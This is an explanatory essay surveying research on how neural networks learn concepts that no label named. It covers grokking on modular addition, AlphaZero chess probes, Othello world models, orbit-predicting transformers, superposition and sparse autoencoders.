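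A property typical of the category occurs in its members with probability p, and other combinations of item and property occur with probability q. The category has Kₒ items and K_f typical properties, out of Nₒ items and N_f properties in total. The network doesn't learn the category if its coherence C is below 1. If the first fraction equals 1, a category with 40 items and 40 typical properties has a coherence of about 1.26, just enough to be learned.

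### When the same direction works in different contexts

A direction for "animal" is more useful if it works for many kinds of animal. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, examine this with squares and circles that are either red or blue. Subtracting a network's average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a shape direction for red shapes, and the same subtraction for blue shapes gives another. Their measure, α, is 1 if the two directions are parallel and 0 if at right angles. A probe trained only on red shapes classifies blue ones better when α is higher.

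For a linear network that always has the best output weights for its current hidden layer, and under some symmetry assumptions, they calculate where α ends up:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

νₓ compares how strongly the inputs distinguish particular pairings of shape and colour with how strongly they distinguish shape alone. ν_y does the same for the targets. If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. If the four kinds of object are unrelated in both the inputs and the targets, νₓ and ν_y are both 1 and α is 0.

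The intermediate case is more relevant to new concepts. Suppose people give four coloured shapes unrelated names, so ν_y = 1. If squares look alike in the inputs whatever their colour (νₓ = 0.04), α is still about 0.67. The network forms a partly shared shape direction even though no label separates shape from colour.

In practice, the directions seldom line up perfectly. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, α levelled off well below 1. They also found that α depends less on the targets and more on the inputs in networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero.

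### Reweighting features fixed at the start

Training can also reduce the error while hardly changing the hidden units. If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how much the output for x would change if each weight increased slightly. The architecture and the random starting weights determine these sensitivities, which therefore act as a fixed set of features. Training only changes how much each feature contributes to the output. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*.

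If a network has a single hidden unit, max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the unit is initially on when x₁ is positive. Ordinary training might raise w₂ to 1, so that the unit is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive. In the straight-line approximation, training can still change the network's output, but the boundary between on and off stays at x₁ = 0 however long training lasts.

Whether training is lazy depends largely on the scale of the network's output. If we multiply the output by 100, a weight change one hundredth as large has the same effect. The weights then move so little that the sensitivities barely change. Chizat and colleagues prove that almost any model whose initial output is zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor.

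Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, repeat one of their demonstrations, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With a factor of 0.1, the incoming weights of the 200 units grow and gather around the directions of the three units. With a factor of 30, the weights hardly move, although the error still falls.

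Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but Simon and colleagues think everyone agrees that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must change during training. Whether a very wide network meets this condition depends on how its final-layer weights shrink as the network gets wider. The condition is weak, because activations can change in useless ways.

Fodor's picture of selection fits lazy training fairly well, since the network has its basic features before it sees an example, but it fits ordinary training less well. When Chizat and colleagues made standard image networks lazy, the networks performed worse than before, and no better than some classical linear methods. Lazy training may still matter for language models. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a narrower task, is close to lazy. If so,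 a model might learn the new task mostly by reweighting features from its earlier training.

### What fixed features cost

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes a light bulb controlled by k of n switches, where flipping any of the k changes whether the bulb is on. The bulb shows the parity of those k switches, which means whether an odd or even number of them is on. "Exactly one of two" is the case k = 2. The learner sees random settings of all n switches and has to work out which k control the bulb.

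With 100 switches, of which 5 matter, there are 75,287,520 possible sets. If we write each switch as +1 or −1, the parity of a set is the product of its members. Over random settings, the parities of any two different sets are completely uncorrelated. A feature that accounts for a large share of one parity can therefore account for little of the others. For N features fixed in advance, the share of the variation they can explain, averaged over all the possible sets, is at most

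N / 75,287,520

A million fixed features can explain at most 1.3 percent on average. Yet five hidden units are enough once the network knows which switches matter. If c of those switches are on, this sum is 1 when c is odd and 0 when c is even:

c − 2max(0, c − 1) + 2max(0, c − 2) − 2max(0, c − 3) + 2max(0, c − 4)

Even if such a small network exists, gradient descent may not be able to find it. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent can learn parities for certain distributions of inputs. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) gives the details of this result. A network with one hidden layer can reach a very small loss with a number of units and training steps that grows only as a power of n. Methods with fixed features and the same limit on size keep a loss of at least 1/3, compared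 with a loss of 1 for always answering 0.

The choice of inputs matters a lot here. Daniely and Malach mixed uniformly random inputs with others that give information about which bits matter. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) explains how such information helps in a related problem. The first update to the weights is roughly proportional to the average of the label times the input. This average adds up the patterns that matter, so the network can move towards the right combination without trying every combination.

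If all the settings are uniformly random, this average is zero for every switch, and training must rely on weaker signals. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* notes that the data look like noise until the learner has found the right set of switches. A network gains a large advantage from changing its features only if the data contain a signal that gradient descent can follow.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that, for one type of network, the solution with the largest margin gives equally strong weights to all the switches that matter and none to the rest. The margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's, for weights of a given total size. Training by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights came close to this largest-margin solution.

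### A formula for the features that grow

For the switches, we know in advance which inputs matter. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a rule that predicts which ones a trained network emphasises in ordinary tasks. If W is the grid of weights in the first layer and f is the network's output, they propose that

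WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The left side describes how strongly the layer responds to each input and combination of inputs. On the right, ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Multiplying each pair of entries in this list gives a grid, the gradient outer product, and the right side averages that grid over the training examples. For a network that computes x₁x₂, the list is (x₂, x₁, 0, 0, …). If each x is +1 or −1 at random, the average grid has a 1 on the diagonal for each of the first two inputs and zeros everywhere else. The rule predicts that the layer will amplify those two inputs and ignore the rest. A similar rule applies to deeper layers, with the activations entering the layer in place of x.

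Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the rule on photographs of faces. In four tasks, such as detecting smiles or neckties, the correlation between the rule's two sides was at least 0.97 in the first layer. Across 121 tasks using tabular data, the median correlation for each layer was above 0.85.

The rule also revealed an unintended feature in a network trained to detect lipstick. The network was 90.8 percent accurate, but it relied on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. The network had learned something about eyes that went with lipstick in the photographs.

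The rule relates the weights to the function the network computes at the same moment, so it does not fully explain how a feature first arises. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version of the rule for linear networks with L layers, in which WᵀW is proportional to the right side raised to the power 1/L. The paper also gives examples of non-linear networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and break the rule. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", though often strikingly accurate.

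*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) starts instead from the fact that, when training with weight decay converges, the loss gradient and the decay must cancel exactly at each weight. It then derives an alternative formula for the features, which also reproduces sudden progress on parity tasks.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) presents a simplified model of how features build up across layers. Each layer keeps the combinations of its current features that are most strongly related to the labels, then passes them through a non-linear step to produce the next layer's features. Unlike a lazy network, whose features are fixed before it sees any labels, this model has a new set of features at every layer, and each set depends on the task. Emphasising some inputs over others is still a kind of selection, but the non-linear step produces features that were not among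 the inputs, and the next layer can select from these.

### A network that adds numbers by rotating them

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7, because the count returns to 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

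By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network then works in three steps:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

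 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c a score:

 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. For k = 14, the angle for 100 is 140.2 degrees and the angle for 20 is 172.0 degrees. These angles add up to 312.2 degrees, which is the angle for 7.

One frequency is not enough to single out 7, because 15 has an angle of 309.0 degrees and scores 0.998, almost the same as 7's score of 1. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At least one of these separates the two answers clearly, since 15 scores −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five counted equally, 7 would have a total score of 5 and 15 would have about 1.4.

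Causal interventions support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 percent. Nanda and colleagues also restricted the hidden activity to the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines, which halved the loss. When they removed those ten directions instead, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

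The network soon reached perfect accuracy on its training sums but failed on new ones for thousands of passes through the data. Then its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The underlying change was gradual. The network memorised the answers during the first 1,400 passes, built up the rotation method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, and had discarded most of what it had memorised by pass 14,000. It made this change only when trained with weight decay or a similar pressure towards small weights.

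Training can also produce mechanisms other than rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later experiments in which the internal mechanism varied with the training settings. But periodic features recur. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that learned the task from pictures and combined the features using the same identities. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found grokking in models that are not neural networks but learn features from the average gradient outer product.

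### Are the angles a new concept?

Before training, a linear probe could read the angle of a single number from the inputs, because it could learn a separate weight for each of the 113 symbols. It could not read the angle of the sum this way, because that angle depends on products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which no weighted sum of the input symbols can produce. An untrained hidden layer might still make some of this information readable by chance, but the network did not start with a working method. During the memorisation phase, the part of its output at the five frequencies predicted the answers badly.

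If the supplied vocabulary is only a list of 113 unrelated symbols, defining the angles means giving one for each symbol. Adding the addition rule that the examples follow to the vocabulary makes a short definition possible: give each number an angle so that the angle of every sum is the total of the two angles. Only assignments with a whole-number frequency satisfy this definition. The examples therefore contained enough information to determine this family of features, although no input or target included an angle. The concept was already in the human vocabulary, since Nanda and colleagues recognised it from ordinary trigonometry.

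The interventions leave little doubt that the network uses the angles. The angles are a reusable representation in a limited sense, since the network uses the same angle for 20 in every sum that contains 20. But the network has only one task, so the experiment cannot show whether a feature formed this way would guide behaviour across many contexts.

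## Concepts that no label or target named

Researchers have searched several networks, including the one that learned to add on a clock, for concepts missing from the training signal. Since 2014, they have examined networks trained on photographs, product reviews, board games and planetary orbits.

Some of these concepts were missing only from the labels, as "spicy" was in the recipe example. Others were also missing from the inputs. For example, a list of moves in a board game doesn't show the board, so a learner has to work out the position from the moves. The position still affects the data because it determines which moves are legal, and no learner could acquire a concept that had no effect on the data.

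### Beds and lamps in a network that learned only scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs labeled with 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. They compared it with a network of the same design trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs labeled with 1,000 kinds of object.

They first tested which parts of a photograph the scene network needed. They took pictures in which people had outlined every object and repeatedly removed the object that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87 percent of bedrooms and the wall in only 28 percent. The bookcase remained in 96 percent of bookstores.

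Next they examined individual units. For each one, they found the images that activated it most, then covered small patches of those images to see which region was responsible. Online workers looked at 60 such regions, described what the regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. In the last of the layers that scan the image, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Six responded to lamps, each to a different type, and nine to people. The scene network had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained with object labels.

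The number of units for an object correlated with how often the object appeared in scenes (0.54), and more strongly with the number of scene categories for which it was the most useful clue (0.84). As in Hinton's family-tree network, training favoured features that helped with the task.

The workers could name only themes they had words for, so this method would miss a unit that detected anything else. Removing a lamp from a photograph also tests only whether the network needs that part of the image, not whether it uses a particular lamp unit. Later researchers automated the search for nameable units with a method called network dissection. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues note in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that others have used it to measure the conditions under which such units appear.

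### One unit for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only target was the next byte, usually a single letter. The model had one layer of 4,096 units and read each review from beginning to end.

To see what the units encoded, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews using the model's activations. They used a penalty on large weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero, and found that one unit carried almost all the relevant information. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together and 94.09 percent for the best method at the time.

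They also held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the model wrote. The positive setting produced praise such as "Best hammock ever!", and the negative setting produced complaints, although some contained a favourable sentence. They showed samples without counting how often the intervention worked, so this is weaker evidence than the classification scores.

No target named sentiment, but the text is full of words such as "disappointed", and a model that tracks whether a review is favourable can better predict what comes next. The feature was also suited to the product reviews it was learned from. On reviews of local businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples increased 10,000-fold. Radford and colleagues suggest that one reason is that product reviews don't discuss hospitality or atmosphere. Concepts in later language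 models are usually spread over many units, so researchers now look for directions rather than single units, often with dictionary methods.

### Number units and the untrained baseline

In 2019 Khaled Nasr and two co-authors reported units tuned to number in a network trained only to recognise objects. Each unit responds most to one number of items, say eight dots, and less to larger or smaller numbers. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up, compares these units to the "number neurons" of animals and extends the finding to the empty set. No training label named a number, so number looked like a concept the network had formed as a by-product of training.

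To remove the effects of training, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network. This kept the same weights but destroyed the arrangement that training had produced. When they showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots, they still found number-selective units. KAIST, the team's university in South Korea, describes a fuller version of the study from 2021. The team concluded that layered circuits can produce such abilities without any learning.

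*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes how a unit can come to respond most to a particular number of dots. Some units become more active as the number of dots rises, others become less active, and a later unit adds their activities. Suppose one unit responds to 4, 8 and 16 dots with activities of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and another with 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The sums are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2, so the later unit responds most to eight dots. A large random network will contain some units like this by chance.

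Number units therefore do not show that object training created a concept of number. Training may still matter for harder images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet on realistic scenes and found that groups of units together encoded the number of items only in the trained version. This is probably because a network has to separate objects from their background before their number can affect its activity, which is trivial for dots on a plain background.

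The same question applies to the scene network, since Zhou and colleagues compared two trained networks. Random weights seem very unlikely to distinguish six types of lamp, but testing an untrained network would have settled the question.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up ideas such as king safety from human games. Its programmers supplied the rules, however, and the network received the full position as input. McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in its activations.

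They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For instance, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose authors had written its rules for judging positions by hand. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a linear probe to the layer's 16,384 activations. A penalty on large weights made the probe rely on only a few activations. For most concepts the probe learned from 100,000 positions from human games, and the researchers tested it on others. They scored it with

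r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Before training, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position very poorly. After 64,000 training steps, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many concepts became easier to read at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run developed in much the same way. One probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies. Other concepts, including several about pawns, were hard or impossible to read at any point.

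### What a probe can and cannot show

McGrath and colleagues discuss a basic difficulty with probing AlphaZero. The input already contains the whole position, so it determines every concept they tested. No later layer can carry more information about a concept c than the input x does:

I(c; layer) ≤ I(c; x)

A layer can make information easier to use. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared the probe's accuracy on each layer with its accuracy on the input. Most concepts counted as evidence only if the probe was more accurate on a layer than on the input.

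A second control tests whether a probe is memorising. McGrath and colleagues gave every position a random number and trained probes to predict it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed a similar check for language in 2019, the control task, which gives every word an arbitrary label so that a probe can succeed only by memorising the pairings. If a probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on, say, parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech proves little about the network.

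A probe that passes these controls may still be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score was better for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for an imminent capture, because a separate part of the program searches through exchanges of pieces. AlphaZero's network apparently encoded a related quantity that included the capture.

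A probe's failure to detect a concept is also ambiguous. If a network encodes a threat to the queen separately for each square, a probe limited to a few activations will detect it on the most common squares and miss it on the rest. Several concepts were easy to read in early layers but harder in later ones. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

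Interventions would test whether AlphaZero uses the concepts the probes detect, but they are difficult in chess because changing a position to remove one concept often changes others. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can change the activations directly instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces. McGrath and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Their probes could find only concepts that someone had already written down, so they could not detect any ideas of AlphaZero's that people lacked.

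### A board that is in neither the inputs nor the targets

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any enemy discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of its own colour, and every move must flip at least one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. The model received only the sequence of moves, written with one symbol for each of the 60 squares where players can move. The symbols' vectors started out random, so they didn't indicate which squares were neighbours, and no symbol stood for a colour or a flip.

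The model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time in new games, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. After training on the rest, the model made illegal choices only 0.02 percent of the time.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error in any layer.

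| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network's errors show that the more powerful probe could not work out the board by itself. To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations x in small steps until the probe read a board B′ that differed in one square:

x ← x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

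L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′. If the model uses the board, its predicted moves should change to those legal on B′. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 to 0.12. It fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach, which were certainly not in the training data.

Li and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) revised this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on the same model to label each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues had probed for black and white instead. A disc is black if either it belongs to the opponent or Black is about to move, but not both. No single weighted sum can compute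 "one but not both", as the two-input network showed, so a linear probe for black fails even when ownership is easy to read.

Their untrained baseline is odd because its accuracy was 37 percent or lower, while guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gave 61.8 percent. Their interventions are more convincing. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about what the earlier method achieved with many small steps. Adding the "empty" direction made the model treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors on average. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped.

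The board representation does not explain all of the model's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty. But changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the model probably uses several methods at once.

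Later studies repeated the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board state even from a one-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The researchers matched the models' board features to the real board without labelled examples, with up to 99 percent accuracy, and found that the features were similar across models.

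A short program can compute the board from the moves, so the board is a recombination of them in the loosest sense. But defining the board requires the concept of flipping, which is not among the 60 unrelated symbols the model was given. In this model, the board was hard to read before training and affected behaviour afterwards.

### Angles measured from the Sun

Physics offers a similar test, because the quantities physicists use often differ from those they observe. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built a network called SciNet with a narrow middle layer. One part of the network compresses the observations into a few numbers in that layer, and another part answers questions using only those numbers.

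In their best-known experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict the same two angles for up to 50 later weeks. The data were simulated, with circular orbits, and covered the lifetime of Copernicus. The middle layer had two units, and each week the network could only add a fixed amount to each of them:

r(next week) = r(this week) + b

As seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars but sometimes reverses, so its angle does not grow steadily. As seen from the Sun, Earth moves about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7, without reversing. After training, the network's two units held combinations of these Sun-centred angles, and its predictions had a typical error below 0.4 percent of a full circle. The network did not need to keep the two angles separate, because the sum of two steadily growing angles also grows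 steadily.

One of the two angles was almost given. Seen from the Sun, Earth lies in exactly the opposite direction to the Sun as seen from Earth. The harder one is the Sun-centred angle of Mars, φ_M, which is related to the observed angle θ_M by

tan θ_M = (R_M sin φ_M − R_E sin φ_E) / (R_M cos φ_M − R_E cos φ_E)

φ_E is Earth's angle seen from the Sun, and the R's are the sizes of the two orbits. Earth is inside Mars's orbit, so a line from Earth towards Mars crosses that orbit at only one point. The observations therefore determine φ_M, but only for a learner that has also worked out the relative sizes of the orbits.

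φ_M was absent from the inputs and targets in the same sense as the Othello board. But Iten and colleagues chose two units and a constant weekly step, and these choices account for much of the result. Copernicus had to decide for himself to look for steady motion. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) used the same data but, instead of fixing the step, trained a second network to learn how the stored numbers change over time. That network learned two constant rates, and the stored numbers were again combinations of Sun-centred angles. Training could therefore find constant motion without a fixed step, at least in a very small system with circular orbits.

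SciNet's middle layer also stored the total angular momentum of two colliding objects, and the frequency and damping of a pendulum. The researchers recognised these quantities because they are standard in physics textbooks.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger and more general network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. All the simulations followed Newton's laws, so the researchers asked whether the model had formed Newton's concepts, such as force.

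They gave the model a little data on a new task and examined how it generalised. A model that represents the world through masses, positions and velocities should easily learn tasks based on those quantities. They chose this test over an ordinary probe because several different descriptions of a system may be readable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which one the model relies on.

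In one test they trained the model further on the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, supplying 1 percent of the true values. Its other predictions were poor. They then trained it on force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula that fits, to summarise its predictions. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

with m₁ and m₂ the masses of the planet and the sun, and r the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the masses and positions directly.

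This test may have been partly unfair. Calculating the force requires the planet's mass, m₁, but an orbit contains little information about m₁ because it hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. A model could still have learned how force depends on distance, yet three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello games did so 70.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent for one that started from random weights. A model could pass this check by always giving the same answer, so they also measured how often it gave different answers for different boards. The transformer trained on games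 did so 62.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for the other. In four other network designs, training on games made answers for the same board more consistent, but made answers for different boards differ less often.

The trained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but that board frequently had the same legal moves as the correct one. This fits the training signal, which rewarded the models only for predicting legal moves.

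These results suggest that the board representation has less influence when an Othello model learns something else. They do not contradict the earlier interventions, which showed that the models use this representation to predict moves. But a concept should guide behaviour across many contexts, and by that standard the Othello board is weaker than the probes suggested. However, the further training used in the new test changes the weights and may create a shortcut that bypasses a representation the model already has, so failing the test does not prove that the representation is missing.

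### Newton or Kepler, depending on how far back the network looks

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so at first the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the true coordinates from the trained vectors, R² was about 0.86. Points on a circle came out as a blurred cloud, and a model that represents positions poorly cannot calculate distances accurately.

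In smaller experiments on a wave in one dimension, they found that the error in the map depended on the amount of data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The researchers avoided the problem by giving a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small mistakes then built up quickly as the model predicted further ahead, and it sometimes predicted that a planet would fall into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more stable.

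The new model predicted orbits well, but how it did so depended on how many past positions it could use. These are the approximate R² values of linear probes for two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, much as Kepler described orbits. With two positions, it encoded the force. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

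r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term corrects for its acceleration a, which is proportional to the force. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse, so the most direct way to predict well is to estimate this correction.

This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent force without anyone building Newton's equation into it. It does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because it relies on probes and does not test how the model adapts to new tasks. Force is close to the difference between an accurate prediction and straight-line motion, so a probe might read it from a network that uses it for nothing else. The 0.9 scores do not rule this out, since each network scores that highly even on quantities it seems not to rely on. The task was also easier, because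 each system had a single planet and gravity had the same strength everywhere.

People who already knew Newton's laws chose to use two positions. Training alone would not have favoured that choice, because the network with 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions. That network still formed a concept that no target named, since nobody had given it the dimensions of an ellipse. The concept was Kepler's, which best suited the network's task and the information available to it.

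## Finding features without a list of names

Researchers found Kepler's ellipse in an orbit model because they knew to probe for it. To look for unfamiliar concepts, they can break a network's activations into recurring parts and then try to interpret them.

### Why single units mix several features

The obvious approach is to look at units one by one. This worked fairly well for the lamps and beds in the scene network, but it often fails in language models. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

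A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose a layer with two units has to keep track of three kinds of text: Arabic, DNA sequences, and base64, a code that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It can space three directions evenly around a circle:

- Arabic: (1, 0)
- DNA: (−0.5, 0.87)
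- base64: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit changes for all three kinds of text and the second for two of them, so neither unit represents a single kind of text. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. When the Arabic and DNA features do, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and measuring that point along either direction gives a strength of 0.5 instead of 1.

Layers with many units have room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so they interfere little with one another. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer's capacity for features that later layers can easily read can grow exponentially with its number of units if few features are active at once. The number of units therefore doesn't tightly limit the number of concepts a layer can hold.

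Units can also mix features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on/off unit and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the unit turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit turns on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed unit.

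### Rewriting an activation as a few directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the mixed features. They run a language model on a large amount of text, record the activations h at one layer, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. Its first half, the encoder, gives each feature i in a large dictionary a strength fᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

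ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants cᵢ and b to reduce the loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The directions have length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

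Suppose the activation in the two-unit layer is h = (2, 0), the constants are zero, and each wᵢ equals dᵢ:

| Feature | Direction dᵢ | wᵢ · h | Strength fᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| DNA | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 0 |
| base64 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), so the autoencoder has rewritten two mixed numbers as "Arabic, strength 2". Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also give (2, 0), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both answers have the same reconstruction error, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

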